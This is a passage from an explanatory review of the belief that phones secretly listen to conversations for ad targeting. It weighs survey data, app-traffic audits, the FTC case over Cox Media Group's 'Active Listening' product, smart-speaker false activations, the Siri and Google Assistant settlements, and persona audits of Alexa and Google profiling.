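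But the friend did have an interest in Sonic, and a company might have connected the friend to the writer. Sonic was also running a promotion, which would give the friend a reason to mention it and the chain a reason to advertise widely. An ad for a restaurant the writer can't visit is also a strange result for a company going to the trouble of listening to phone calls. Poorly aimed ads are common, and people have no reason to remember them unless they have just been talking about the product.

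Someone who wanted better evidence could draw a product at random from a long list, talk about it near the phone for a week, and count the ads for it. They would also count the ads for a second product, drawn the same way, that they never mention. The random draw keeps forgotten searches, the season and earlier ads from influencing which product they talk about, and the second product shows roughly how many ads to expect by chance. They would need to repeat this with many products and stop their friends from looking any of them up.

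### What people believe

Segijn and colleagues surveyed 886 people in spring 2023: 300 in the United States, 293 in the Netherlands and 293 in Poland. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data. About 78% of the Americans said they had received a conversation-related ad, compared with 67% of the Dutch and 53% of the Poles. Recipients reported an average of about three or four in the past year. Someone who sees 200 ads a day would get five a year by chance if one ad in 14,600 matched a conversation.

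The researchers first asked people to explain such ads in their own words. These are the answers from people who said they had received one:

| Explanation | United States (233 people) | Netherlands (168) | Poland (123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A device was listening | 47.2% | 20.2% | 27.6% |
| Digital traces | 21% | 11.9% | 10.6% |
| Coincidence | 9.0% | 10.1% | 4.1% |
| Priming | 2.1% | 2.4% | 0% |
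| Did not know | 12.9% | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Gave no clear reason | 19.7% | 36.3% | 41.5% |

Some answers fit more than one row. Many of the unclear answers hinted at listening, so the figure in the top row is probably too low.

On the next page, everyone rated how likely each explanation was. Among the Americans, 72% rated eavesdropping at least somewhat likely, as did 55.8% of the Dutch and 57.1% of the Poles. But in all three countries, people on average rated their earlier online activity as a likelier explanation than eavesdropping. The Americans gave their highest average rating to priming, which almost none of them had thought of by themselves. Many people who say that their phone is listening would therefore also accept duller explanations if offered them, and a survey that asks only about eavesdropping will make the belief look firmer than it is.

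The same team's *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* (2024) also found that the experience was widespread, and that between half and two-thirds of people thought eavesdropping was a likely explanation. Its three samples are exactly the same sizes as those in the team's other study, so it almost certainly describes the same people and is not separate confirmation. It adds that people mainly hear about conversation-related ads on social media, and that the ads cause more negative than positive feelings.

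People believed in eavesdropping more strongly if they had often seen such ads (correlations of 0.21 to 0.32 across the three countries) or often heard about them from others (0.18 to 0.34), and if the ad had followed soon after the conversation (0.18 to 0.23). People remember a conversation best just after having it, so the chance matches they notice will also tend to come soon afterwards. A short delay is therefore weaker evidence of listening than it seems, even though a company that was listening could act at once.

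In the American and Dutch samples, the eavesdropping belief correlated most strongly with conspiracy mentality, a general tendency to believe in conspiracy theories (0.38 and 0.37, with 0.28 in Poland). A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation between people. One of the scale's five statements is that organisations closely monitor all citizens, which is close to the eavesdropping belief, so this overlap may explain part of the correlation.

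Segijn and colleagues expected people who were good with technology to be more sceptical, but found no link in any country. They measured skill with technology through self-ratings on statements such as loving to explore a gadget's features, but someone can love gadgets and know nothing about how companies sell ads. Young people don't seem to be more sceptical either. VideoWeek, a trade publication, reports a YouGov survey in which 18- to 24-year-olds were the most likely to think that a device had listened to them. Of those who had noticed an ad after a conversation about the product, 46% believed this.

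A survey taken at one time can't show what causes what. Seeing many matches may persuade people that their phones are listening, but people who already think so may also watch for matches and count looser ones. The difference between countries is also hard to interpret. Segijn and colleagues suggest that Europeans may trust their privacy laws to forbid the practice, but a different survey company recruited the participants in each country, which could explain some of the gap.

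### Predictions that fit anyone

The eavesdropping inference begins when an ad feels personal. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, tested how easily people find a prediction personal when it has nothing to do with them. They had 238 people fill in astrology and personality questionnaires and play a simulated investment game. Each person then read fictitious predictions about their own future investing, supposedly from an AI system, from astrology and from a personality analysis. Half of the participants, chosen at random, received positive predictions and the other half negative ones.

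Participants rated the predictions on scales from 1 to 7. In the study's statistical model, the AI system's positive predictions had an estimated perceived validity of 5.10 for the reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. Astrology scored 0.66 lower, and the personality analysis scored about the same as the AI. Participants rated the predictions as slightly more personalised than valid, although nothing about them was personal. Lee and colleagues suggest that this may be the Barnum effect, in which people accept a vague statement that would fit almost anyone as an accurate description of themselves.

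Whether a prediction was flattering mattered more than its source. Participants rated negative predictions 1.19 points lower for validity than positive ones, which brings the reference group down to 3.91, just under the middle of the scale. So the finding that people believe made-up predictions holds mainly for predictions they would like to be true.

People who thought more analytically were no more sceptical than others, and neither were people who said they knew more about AI, astrology or personality psychology. People who believed the astrological predictions tended to believe the AI system's too, as did people with stronger paranormal beliefs. Lee and colleagues call this "rational superstition". That seems a little harsh, because the participants had just answered questions and played a game, and had good reason to suppose that the predictions were based on both. Some people also give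 high ratings to whatever a researcher shows them, which would make the ratings of all three sources correlate.

The experiment also had no genuine predictions for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have rated an accurate one higher. It does show that a prediction can seem personal even when the system has used no information about the person. The woman with the tent ad has a stronger case, because the ad was for a specific thing she had been talking about. But an ad for "your next adventure" might have seemed nearly as uncanny to her that evening.

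## Audits of whether phones secretly record conversations

The woman with the tent ad can only watch for more ads, but researchers can also take an app's code apart and read what the app sends over the internet. A phone that passes conversations to an advertising company has to send some data. *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) was the first large audit of this kind, and looked for Android apps that send out sound, pictures or video without making this clear to the user.

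### Searching the traffic of 9,100 apps

Pan and colleagues collected 17,260 apps, most of them from Google Play and the rest from three Chinese app stores. They first examined the apps without running them. About 44% asked for permission to use the microphone, and about the same share contained code that could record sound, although some apps had one without the other. Many apps include code from other companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, and this code gets whatever permissions the user grants to the app. An app's developer may therefore not know everything the app does with the microphone.

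The code shows only what an app could do, so the researchers also ran 9,100 of the apps, as many as they had time for. They mostly chose apps whose permissions or code made them more likely to send out recordings. They used ten real phones because some apps behave differently on a simulated one. Before each test, they cleared the phone and loaded it with decoys, including two pictures of the computer scientist Grace Hopper and a short audio clip, in case an app was uploading files it found there. A program then tapped around the app at random, up to 5,000 times in at most 16 minutes, while the phone's traffic passed through a server that decrypted and saved it.

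Most media files begin with a recognisable sequence of bytes. A JPEG picture, for example, starts with FF D8 FF in hexadecimal. The researchers searched everything the apps had sent for such sequences and checked the results by hand. The search flagged some data as audio, but none of it was a real recording.

They did find 21 cases of apps sending pictures or video, and judged 12 of them to be leaks. The delivery app GoPuff started recording its own screen as soon as someone opened it, and sent the video, which could include the user's ZIP code, to an analytics company called Appsee. Android required no permission for this, and users saw no notice. After Pan and colleagues told GoPuff, it removed Appsee's code and changed its privacy policy. An app for two conferences sent 45 screenshots to a testing company, including one of a message to another attendee. Several photo editors uploaded people's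 pictures without making that clear.

The screen recordings make the null result on audio more informative, because they show that the method could detect an undisclosed recording in an ordinary file format. They also give people some reason to distrust their apps, since the screens of GoPuff's users were secretly recorded, even though the microphone wasn't used.

### What the search could miss

Pan and colleagues also tested their method by writing an app that uploaded every type of file they were looking for. They recovered everything except raw, uncompressed audio. They then tried the method on some well-known apps that use sound. They recovered audio that the apps uploaded in full, but not the audio from Shazam, which identifies songs, because it seemed to send only a compact signature of the sound. Two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, turned speech into text on the phone and uploaded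 the text. So in 2018 ordinary apps were already handling speech in a way that this search could not detect.

Text is also easy to overlook because ten thousand words take up only about 60 kilobytes. Pan and colleagues inspected unusually large transmissions by hand, in case an app had disguised a recording, and found no more media files. But they counted only transmissions of at least 100 kilobytes as large, so an app could have sent a transcript of most of a day's conversation in one piece without prompting a manual check.

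The audit did not cover iPhones or what apps do in the background. Random tapping can't log in to an account, so the audit would have covered very little of what happens in apps that people often suspect, such as Facebook and Instagram. The researchers assumed that apps follow Android's rules, and they excluded traffic from Google's own background software when searching for large transmissions. Their procedure also did not involve anyone talking near the phones, so an app that starts recording when it detects speech might have had nothing to send.

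Pan and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They wrote that finding so little covert recording could be good news or could mean they had missed some.

### Neither confirmed nor disproved

Some news headlines treated the audit as a refutation of the idea that phones secretly record conversations. Kröger and Raschke (2019) objected to this in *Is My Phone Listening in?*, a review of the arguments on both sides. They agreed that nobody had found evidence of companies listening through phones to target ads, but argued that Pan and colleagues' approach "would only uncover highly unsophisticated eavesdropping attempts". They said nobody had ruled out better-hidden eavesdropping by an app, by another company's code inside an app, or by Apple or Google.

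Antonio García Martínez, a former product manager at Facebook, argued that secretly listening to users through their phones would use too much processing power, battery and data. Even at a low quality of 16 kilobits per second, speech takes up about 7 megabytes an hour, and a large company would have to collect this from hundreds of millions of phones. Kröger and Raschke accept such estimates for constant recording and uploading, but point out that a phone could record only at promising moments, process the sound itself and send a few words. Software that recognises a short list of words can run on chips much weaker than a phone's.

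García Martínez had also objected that the phone would need to listen for millions of product names. Kröger and Raschke reply that it could listen for words such as "love" or "enjoyed" and analyse only the speech around them, a method patented for use in targeted advertising. A patent is weak evidence that anyone uses the method, but they do answer his objection.

The second argument is that a large company would risk too much by secretly recording conversations, because discovery would severely damage its reputation. Kröger and Raschke's best counterexample is the ultrasonic beacon, a signal too high-pitched for people to hear, which companies play in shops or hide in television commercials. Several hundred apps have used the microphone to pick up these signals and track where people go and what they watch, often without properly telling them. So some companies have been willing to take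 a similar risk. But researchers discovered the beacons, which suggests that such practices are hard to keep secret once hundreds of apps are involved.

The third argument is that advertisers already have enough other data. Facebook's code alone was in 48% of the apps that Pan and colleagues collected. Conversations are also hard to interpret without knowing the speakers, since someone who mentions a tent may be complaining about one. Kröger and Raschke answer that searches and locations are ambiguous too, and companies pay for those. That is true, but a company that already has good data would gain only what conversations add to it, while taking on all the legal and reputational risk. That gain seems too small for a company like Google or Meta, though it might be enough for a small firm with poor data and little reputation to lose.

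Kröger and Raschke also consider whether an app could pick up speech from a phone's motion sensors, which apps could read at the time without asking permission. In experiments, researchers have recognised a few words from the tiny vibrations that sound causes. But they played the speech through loudspeakers, and another team found that live speech had no apparent effect on the sensors.

Kröger and Raschke decline to estimate how probable secret listening is. They correctly conclude that nobody has disproved it, but no audit could prove that no phone is listening anywhere. A more useful question is how much each audit should lower the probability.

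### What apps do out of sight

In *Panoptes* (2026), Pourali and Mannan examined what Android apps send while the user can't see them, which was one of the gaps in the 2018 audit. They collected 15,456 popular apps and managed to analyse 14,044 of them, using two phones running Android 13. They gave each app every permission it asked for, opened it for ten seconds and then minimised it.

Apps often schedule background work to run after an event, such as the phone restarting or switching from mobile data to Wi-Fi. Waiting for all these events would have taken too long, so Pourali and Mannan triggered the work themselves and recorded what the apps sent. Some apps also encrypt data themselves before sending it, which would have hidden it from a search like Pan and colleagues'. Pourali and Mannan logged the apps' use of the phone's standard encryption functions, so they could often read this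 data too.

Researchers found that 13,068 apps connected to the internet while in the background. Of these, 7,534 used mechanisms that can run even when the user has closed the app. About four in five of the 13,068 sent sensitive information, such as device identifiers or the device's location. The weather app AccuWeather sent the phone's coordinates to another company as soon as the phone started up. A spam-call blocker sent the user's call history, including contacts' names and call lengths.

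Pourali and Mannan's results partly fill the gap about background activity. Apps often keep running after users close them, so an audit that watches only open apps will miss a good deal. But the categories of data they report do not include audio or transcripts of speech, so their study does not count as a second audit that found no eavesdropping. They also did not log in to the apps or test iPhones, and they captured only ordinary web traffic, so they would have missed data sent by other means.

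The study makes secret listening a little more plausible by showing how freely apps operate in the background. But it also shows that phones send out a great deal of location and device data, which makes it easier to explain a well-targeted ad without assuming the phone was listening.

### What a clean audit is worth

Detection power is the probability that a test would find a practice if the practice were happening. Write p for the probability someone gives to secret listening before an audit, and d for the audit's detection power. If the audit never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a clean result:

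P(listening | clean audit) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a man thinks there is a 20% chance that phones secretly record conversations. If an audit has a 90% chance of detecting such recording, a clean result has a probability of 0.1 if phones are recording and 1 if they are not. A clean result should therefore lower his estimate to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2%. If the audit has only a 10% chance of detecting recording, a clean result should lower his estimate to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.8), or about 18%. Both audits would produce the same headline, but only the first should change his mind much.

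"Phones are listening" covers several practices, and Pan and colleagues' audit was more likely to detect some than others. If one app in a thousand uploaded ordinary audio files while open, a random sample of 9,100 apps would contain about nine of them, and the method would very likely catch at least one. If only one of the more than two million Android apps did so, the sample would probably not include it. If the apps sent text instead of audio, the method would miss all of them.

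Suppose the man's 20% consists of 5% for a crude version, in which many apps upload audio files, and 15% for a careful version, in which the phone turns speech into text first. Suppose also that the audit has a 90% chance of detecting the crude version if it exists, and no chance of detecting the careful one. After a clean result, the crude version drops to about 0.5%. The careful version rises slightly, from 15% to nearly 16%, because the probability lost by the crude version is spread over the remaining possibilities. His total falls from 20% to about 16%.

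A believer who hears about the audit and replies that the phone must be sending text is not necessarily making excuses, since Pan and colleagues found two voice assistants that did this. But the believer should still be less confident than before, because the audit nearly rules out one way the belief could be true.

More audits help only if they have different blind spots. If ten independent audits with 10% power each found nothing, together they would lower the man's estimate from 20% to about 8%. But if all ten search for audio files and the phones are sending text, they will all miss it for the same reason.

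### Testing the ads instead

Another approach is to look at the ads rather than at how information might leave the phone. Many people have tried this at home by talking near their phone for a few days about a product they have never searched for and watching which ads appear. Kröger and Raschke mention people who say they then saw ads for the product, including a YouTube user who claimed in 2017 to show this happening on Facebook.

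These demonstrations are weak evidence. As with the tent ad, an earlier ad may have prompted the choice of product, and people notice matching ads more readily when they have the product in mind. They are also unlikely to post a video if nothing happens. A test that finds no matching ads is no more reliable, because an experiment with one product and one phone would probably miss an effect even if there were one.

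A newspaper or a security company could easily run a better test by playing conversations about pet food to some phones for half an hour a day, keeping identical phones in a silent room, and comparing the ads each group receives. But with one topic and a few phones, the groups could still differ by chance, and a new phone with no history may not get the same ads as one someone has used for years.

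Researchers could learn more from a larger version of the random draw suggested for the tent ad. They could list 200 topics on paper, draw 100 by lot for people to talk about near their phones, and never mention the rest. The phones would include iPhones, and their owners would stay logged in to their usual accounts. The researchers would record every ad for a week. People who didn't know which topics had been discussed would then decide which ads matched which of the 200 topics. A scorer who knew that someone had talked about tents might count an ad for hiking boots as a match, but reject an equally loose match for a topic that nobody had mentioned.

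The researchers should also type a third set of topics into a search engine. If these searches don't lead to more matching ads, the test can't detect ordinary targeting, and finding no effect of speech would be weak evidence that phones don't record conversations.

Suppose that each topic has a 10% chance of a matching ad during the week if nobody is listening, and that listening would raise this to 30% for the spoken topics. With 100 topics in each group, the researchers would expect about 30 matches for the spoken topics and 10 for the others. At the usual 5% significance threshold, the test would have about a 95% chance of detecting this difference. But if a company acted on only one in 50 of the topics it heard, the researchers would expect about 12 matches and 10, and the chance of detecting the difference would drop to around 7%. To raise that chance to 90%, they would need roughly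 6,000 topics in each group.

This test would cover most of what Pan and colleagues could not see. It could detect listening whether the phone sends sound or text, and whether an app or the phone's maker is responsible, as long as the result is more ads on the spoken topics. It would miss a company that stored conversations and used them a year later. A positive result also would not show who was listening, so researchers would have to go back to analyzing network traffic to find out.

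### The company that said it was listening

In late 2023, Cox Media Group seemed to confirm the belief that phones listen to conversations. The American company runs local television and radio stations and sells marketing services to small businesses, and it had begun to offer them a product called "Active Listening". MediaPost's *Cox Media Group Claims It Can Target Ads Based On Conversations* quotes the opening of the company's web page: "It's True. Your Devices Are Listening to You."

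The idea was that a business would claim a territory with a radius of 10 or 20 miles, and software would find people there who had talked about needing what the business sold. 404 Media's *Marketing Company Claims That It Actually Is Listening to Your Phone*, which exposed the product that December, lists remarks the company said it could detect, such as "Do I see mold on the ceiling?" The company told customers on its website that this was legal because people usually consent when they accept an app's terms and conditions. According to EMARKETER's *‘Active Listening’ pitch deck prompts questions about ad targeting and privacy*, the service cost $100 a day for a 10-mile radius and $200 a day for a 20-mile radius.

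Cox soon deleted the material from its website and said that it did not "listen to any conversations", according to ZDNET's *New report claims your phone, TV, and smart speaker are spying*. In 2024 someone leaked Cox's sales slides for the product, which 404 Media published in *Here’s the Pitch Deck for ‘Active Listening’ Ad Targeting*. In the slides, Cox claimed that the service drew on voice and behavioural data from more than 470 sources, and named Google, Amazon and Facebook as partners. Google removed Cox from its partner programme for advertisers after 404 Media asked about it. In Gizmodo's *Pitch Deck Gives New Details on Company’s Plan to Listen*, Amazon said that it had never worked with Cox on the product. Facebook's owner, Meta, said the slides listed it only as a general marketing partner.

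In May 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced a proposed settlement with Cox and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works. MindSift had supplied the service, which Cox sold under its own name. The FTC's complaint against Cox, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation*, alleges that the service used no voice data and that Cox was reselling lists of email addresses from data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, for far more than it had paid. According to the complaint, the lists contained people from all over the country, and only a fraction lived near the business paying for the service.

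Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each to compensate the customers. The FTC finalized the settlement on August 26, 2026. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* (2026) reports that the orders last for 20 years and that none of the companies admitted wrongdoing. In a statement quoted in The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026), Cox said that its local marketing team had relied on a vendor's materials.

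Because the companies settled, no court tested the allegations. But the FTC would have had a more serious case if it had found real recordings. It said that using people's voice data without adequate consent would itself have broken the law, and that clicking through an app's terms was not adequate consent. This weakens a believer's possible argument that a company caught listening would rather be accused of falsely claiming to listen. The allegation also agrees with Cox's 2023 denial that it listened to conversations.

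The case concerns only one product, so it can't show that no other company listens. But it removes what had looked like the best direct evidence that a company did.

### How the boast fed the theory

People tend to believe confessions because they assume nobody would falsely admit to something shameful, but in a sales pitch the shameful part can attract customers. Cox wrote on its website, "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." A firm reselling ordinary email lists has a good reason to claim it has remarkable technology, while a firm that was really tapping people's phones would have a good reason to keep quiet. Cox's boast was therefore probably about as likely whether or not it was tapping phones, and may even have been less likely if it was.

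When CMG's slides leaked, Pixel Envy's *Here's the Pitch Deck for CMG's 'Active Listening' Ad Targeting* offered "a far simpler explanation: they are lying". But PhoneArena's *Leaked pitch deck proves that your phone is listening* presented the slides as proof. Even a marketing professional who had heard the pitch was taken in, telling 404 Media that it "confirmed my worst fears" and that they had immediately removed all their Amazon Echo smart speakers.

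The pitch was believable partly because the folk theory was already popular. On its website, Cox started with something many people had heard, that a phone has to listen for phrases such as "Hey Siri", and implied that advertisers could therefore obtain conversations. A small business owner who had once seen a suspicious ad would have found this easy to believe. News of the product then gave other people a new reason to believe the theory, although the sellers had no more evidence for it than the public had.

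Willison (2026), a software developer who has long argued against the belief that phones eavesdrop, thinks Cox's team invented "active listening" as an impressive name for ordinary ad targeting, then got carried away by the metaphor. He takes the FTC's announcement as support for this. His explanation may be true of some of Cox's sales staff, but it seems too kind to MindSift, the supplier. The FTC's *In the Matter of MindSift LLC* alleges that MindSift itself told customers "Yes, your devices are listening to you" and wrote answers for Cox to give to doubtful customers. One answer put voice-related behaviour at 40% to 50% of the behavioural data the service used, but according to the FTC the true share was zero.

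The correction came about two and a half years after the boast. Many people who saw the headlines in 2023 or 2024 will never hear about it, and those who do may remember only that a company got into trouble over phones that listen. Willison, who has tried to debunk the belief, describes the effort as unrewarding.

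## Voice assistants and the recordings that were real

The eavesdropping belief is also hard to debunk because some devices really have recorded private conversations. Someone who says that a voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Google Assistant or Apple's Siri, is "listening" could mean that the device waits for a spoken command, that it sometimes records by mistake, that employees or contractors hear some of the recordings, or that the company uses what people say to choose ads. Each of these is true of at least one large company, although the good evidence about ads concerns only what people say to the assistant on purpose. A person can accept all four without believing that the device records everything they say.

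### Waiting for the wake word

A smart speaker is a loudspeaker with microphones and a built-in voice assistant. The microphones are always on so that a small program on the speaker can detect a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", which the user says before a command. The speaker normally sends no sound to the company until the program finds a match.

In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained full control of a first-generation Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic to work out how it detects its wake word. The speaker gives each possible wake word a score from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.57, its light comes on and it starts sending sound to Amazon. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 counts as a near miss, and the sound stays on the speaker. The threshold for sending sound drops to 0.43 while the speaker is playing music or handling a call.

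A more powerful program on Amazon's computers then checks for the wake word again, and stops the speaker from sending more sound if it doesn't detect it. By then the speaker has already sent one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If both programs are wrong, the speaker can easily send ten seconds or more. All the major manufacturers used a second check like this. Every speaker but one turned its light on whenever it was sending sound. The exception, made by Xiaomi, seemed to upload near misses with its light off.

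Amazon could raise the threshold, but then the speaker would ignore more real commands. *A Theoretical Framework for Acoustic Neighbor Embeddings* (2024) describes this trade-off and argues that some wake words are inherently easier to confuse with other speech. So we should expect mistaken recordings even from a company with no interest in private conversations.

### How often speakers record by mistake

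In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) measured how often this happens by playing 134 hours of television to smart speakers in Boston and London. The 12 shows, which included *The Office* and *Narcos*, contained over a million words. The researchers filmed the speakers to see when they lit up, recorded their network traffic, and checked the logs that Amazon and Google let users see. They used the subtitles to exclude cases in which a character had actually said the wake word.

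They found no evidence of constant recording. The worst case was a Google Home Mini, which activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour during *The West Wing*. Averaged over all the shows, the highest rate was 0.40 an hour, for Microsoft's Cortana and for an older Echo Dot with "Echo" as its wake word, followed by Apple's HomePod at 0.38. Most activations were short, but about half of the HomePod's lasted at least four seconds and a tenth at least ten. The speakers sent sound to the company in almost every activation.

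The sounds that activated the speakers by mistake were often ordinary words or phrases. "I'm sorry" set off the HomePod, and "pickle" set off an Echo. But most of these mistakes happened less than a quarter of the time when the same audio was repeated, so a user who tries to recreate one will usually fail.

Many people heard a higher figure. In early 2020 CBS News reported that speakers could start recording up to 19 times a day, a preliminary result that Dubois and colleagues later replaced. At 0.40 activations an hour, a speaker would activate about ten times in 24 hours of non-stop dialogue, which is more talk than most homes have.

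Television differs from conversation at home, and manufacturers have updated their software since, so the current rate could be higher or lower. Other studies have mostly looked for words that cause mistakes rather than measuring how often mistakes happen. *LeakyPick* (2020) found 89 English words that reliably woke an Echo Dot set to "Alexa". In *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023), researchers used a search algorithm to create false wake words and woke every assistant they tested, but some of these words sounded so much like the real ones that a person might have made the same mistake.

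### The people who heard the recordings

In the summer of 2019, news organisations reported that people were listening to recordings from voice assistants to transcribe and label them. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* recounts the Siri case, which the Guardian broke. A contractor said that accidental activations routinely captured sensitive conversations, that the sound of a zip was often enough to activate Siri, and that the recordings came with the user's location and contact information.

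Apple had never explicitly told users that people might review their requests. It stopped the programme within a week of the report. Later that month it apologised and promised to stop keeping audio by default and to let reviewers hear only recordings from users who had opted in. Schönherr and colleagues note that many other companies also paused their reviews.

The account comes from one contractor. Apple's response confirms its main point, that people had been listening to Siri recordings, but not how often those recordings were accidental or sensitive. MacRumors (2025) notes that Apple's policies have long said that it does not associate such recordings with a specific user. This may be compatible with the contractor's account. According to Schönherr and colleagues, Apple stored recordings under a random identifier but promised to separate them from details such as location and contacts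 only after six months. A reviewer could therefore have had a good idea of who was speaking without seeing a name.

The reviewers listened to recordings to improve speech recognition, and their work did not involve advertising. A company that wanted to target ads at hundreds of millions of people would not pay contractors to listen to them one at a time.

### What the settlements settled

Users sued Apple in August 2019 in *Lopez v. Apple*, a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The court dismissed their first complaint in February 2021 because it gave too few concrete details about the recordings. MacRumors reports that they filed again that September, focusing on the claim that Apple had used Siri recordings for targeted advertising, and the court let this version go ahead. The complaint closely resembles the tent ad. According to a summary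 by the law firm Foley, users said they had seen ads for very specific things they had discussed in private, after Siri had activated by accident.

In December 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over Siri. In the agreement, quoted in Axios' *Apple reaches $95 million settlement in Siri lawsuit. What to know* (2025), Apple "continues to deny any and all alleged wrongdoing and liability". Apple also agreed to delete Siri recordings made before October 2019, according to CyberInsider. The judge gave final approval on October 16, 2025, according to *The Courts Granted Final Approval for Apple Siri Litigation for $95 Million* by Lowey, one of the users' law firms.

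Google faced a similar case. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reports that users accused the company of recording private conversations after "false accepts", its term for wrongly detected wake words, and using the recordings to send targeted ads. Google denied wrongdoing. The court gave the settlement final approval in October 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, reports that $22.7 million will go to the lawyers and between $2 and $56 to each of 1.49 million claimants.

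These payments are weak evidence that recordings reached advertisers. A judge can approve a settlement as fair without deciding whether the accusations are true. CyberInsider puts Apple's annual profit at $93.74 billion, which means Apple earns the $95 million it agreed to pay in about nine hours. A company might well pay that to avoid a trial even if it had never given a recording to an advertiser, and MacRumors says there is no evidence that Apple ever did.

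The settlements also combine a well-supported claim with a poorly supported one. According to Courthouse News, the Siri class covers people whose private communications Apple obtained "and/or" shared with third parties after an accidental activation. Someone could therefore qualify because of a recording that no advertiser was involved with. A headline about a payout for "eavesdropping" omits this distinction, and few readers will look up the class definition.

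### Nine Echoes and a control

The better evidence on ads comes from audits that use personas, invented users whose accounts and behaviour the researchers control. For *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem* (2023), Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an assigned interest such as fashion, dating or pets. They installed the 50 most-reviewed skills (Alexa's apps) from the matching category on each speaker and used a synthetic voice to speak the skills' sample commands. A tenth Echo, the control, received no skills or commands.

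The researchers then visited 200 websites from a browser logged in to each account. These sites run their ad auctions partly in the visitor's browser, so the researchers could see advertisers' bids. Advertisers tend to bid more for people they know something about, so a higher bid suggests they have received information about the visitor.

Installing the skills made no discernible difference to the bids. After the spoken commands, the median bid was higher for all nine personas than for the control, ranging from about twice as high for health and fitness to five times for pets. The difference was statistically significant for six of the nine. The figure of up to 30 times higher in the paper's abstract compares the control's average with the highest bids for health and fitness, one of the three personas without a significant difference.

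The ads themselves were less clear. The researchers collected 20,210 and examined 334 by hand. Only the health and fitness persona received Amazon ads for a dehumidifier and essential oils, which matched skills about air quality and essential oils. Only the smart home persona, which had used a Dyson skill, received ads for Dyson vacuum cleaners. But only the religion persona received ads for Kindles and Wi-Fi routers, so an ad can appear on just one account for no obvious reason. The two personas with matching ads were also among the three whose bids were not significantly higher.

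Each interest had only one account, and all nine shared a single control, so an unusual control account could have distorted every comparison. The similar bids before the commands make this less likely. The data Amazon provided at the researchers' request also listed advertising interests for three of the personas, including "Fashion" for the fashion one. After the researchers published a draft, Amazon changed its Alexa privacy pages to say that it uses people's interactions with Alexa to target ads, which is stronger evidence than the bids.

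Iqbal and colleagues studied records of which skills people use and what they ask for. They write that Amazon does not directly use the voice recordings to target ads, although it has patented the idea. Their experiment could not test that claim and did not involve any background conversation.

### Which commands count

*Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues, 2024) compared Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri without third-party skills. The researchers created new accounts, played each account questions or commands designed to suggest a single trait or interest, and used the companies' data-access tools to see which labels appeared. They played 24,530 queries over 20 months.

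Alexa's results were the simplest, in that general questions about fashion or pets never produced a label, while commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the right one every time. This held for all seven interests tested, and the label took about eight days on average to appear. The pattern may help explain why Iqbal and colleagues found interests in Amazon's files for only three of their nine personas, since many Alexa skills have little to do with shopping.

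Google Assistant labeled accounts inconsistently. It assigned the intended label to 80% of the accounts that posed as renters and 70% of those that posed as married, but to none of those that posed as parents. The changes took 18 days on average, compared with about two for the same queries typed on the web. The researchers found no labels for Siri, although Apple's policy would allow them. They could see only what the companies disclosed, so the evidence that Apple does no profiling is weaker than if they had also measured ads.

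They also created 200 Google accounts and left them unused for a week. Google labelled 195 of them as homeowners without children. These labels matter for interpreting another audit, *From Speech to Data* (Ma and Chen, 2024), which reached the more alarming conclusion that Google builds profiles from the voice itself.

Ma and Chen first gave each of their Google accounts a profile by having a program browse the web. They then played neutral commands, such as setting and cancelling a timer, in a voice of the opposite sex to the profile's. After about 50 commands, one account's income label had changed from "moderately high" to "high", and its education label from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree. Up to five of the eight categories changed. Since timers have nothing to do with income, Ma and Chen inferred that Google was using the sound of the voice.

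But they don't describe a matching account that was given no voice commands after the browsing, so the label changes could have been a delayed effect of the browsing. Also, the sex label, which a voice should affect most directly, never changed on these accounts.

In another test, they gave a new account ten commands in a female voice, with content that suggested a married man with a high income who worked in finance. Most of the resulting labels look different next to the unused accounts:

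| Category | 200 unused accounts (Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues) | New account after ten commands (Ma and Chen) |
|---|---|---|
| Household income | Moderately high (194) | Moderately high |
| Employer size | Large (195) | Large |
| Home | Owner (195) | Owner |
| Parenting | Not a parent (195) | Not a parent |
| Relationship | Not enough information (104), in a relationship (92), married (4) | Married |
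| Education | Not enough information (196), high school diploma (4) | High school diploma |
| Industry | Not enough information (200) | Finance |

Google also gave the first four labels to nearly every unused account. "Married" and "finance" probably come from the content of the commands rather than the sound of the voice. The account was also labelled female, which fits the voice and not the content, but a guess would be right half the time. So the two audits agree reasonably well that Google can learn from what people ask its assistant. Ma and Chen's further claim about the sound of the voice needs a test with silent control accounts and many more profiles.

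### Could an accident explain the tent ad?

Suppose the woman had a smart speaker on the table at lunch and talked with her friend about tents for one minute. At 0.40 mistaken activations an hour, the chance of one starting in that minute is about 1 in 150, and it would probably capture only a few seconds. Amazon or Google would then have to treat that fragment of conversation as a sign of interest. This seems unlikely, because Alexa ignored even complete questions about products unless they came with a shopping command. The labels also took a week or more to appear in the companies' records, while her ad appeared the same evening, although a company might use information before it appears there. Her friend's search for tents is a much better explanation.

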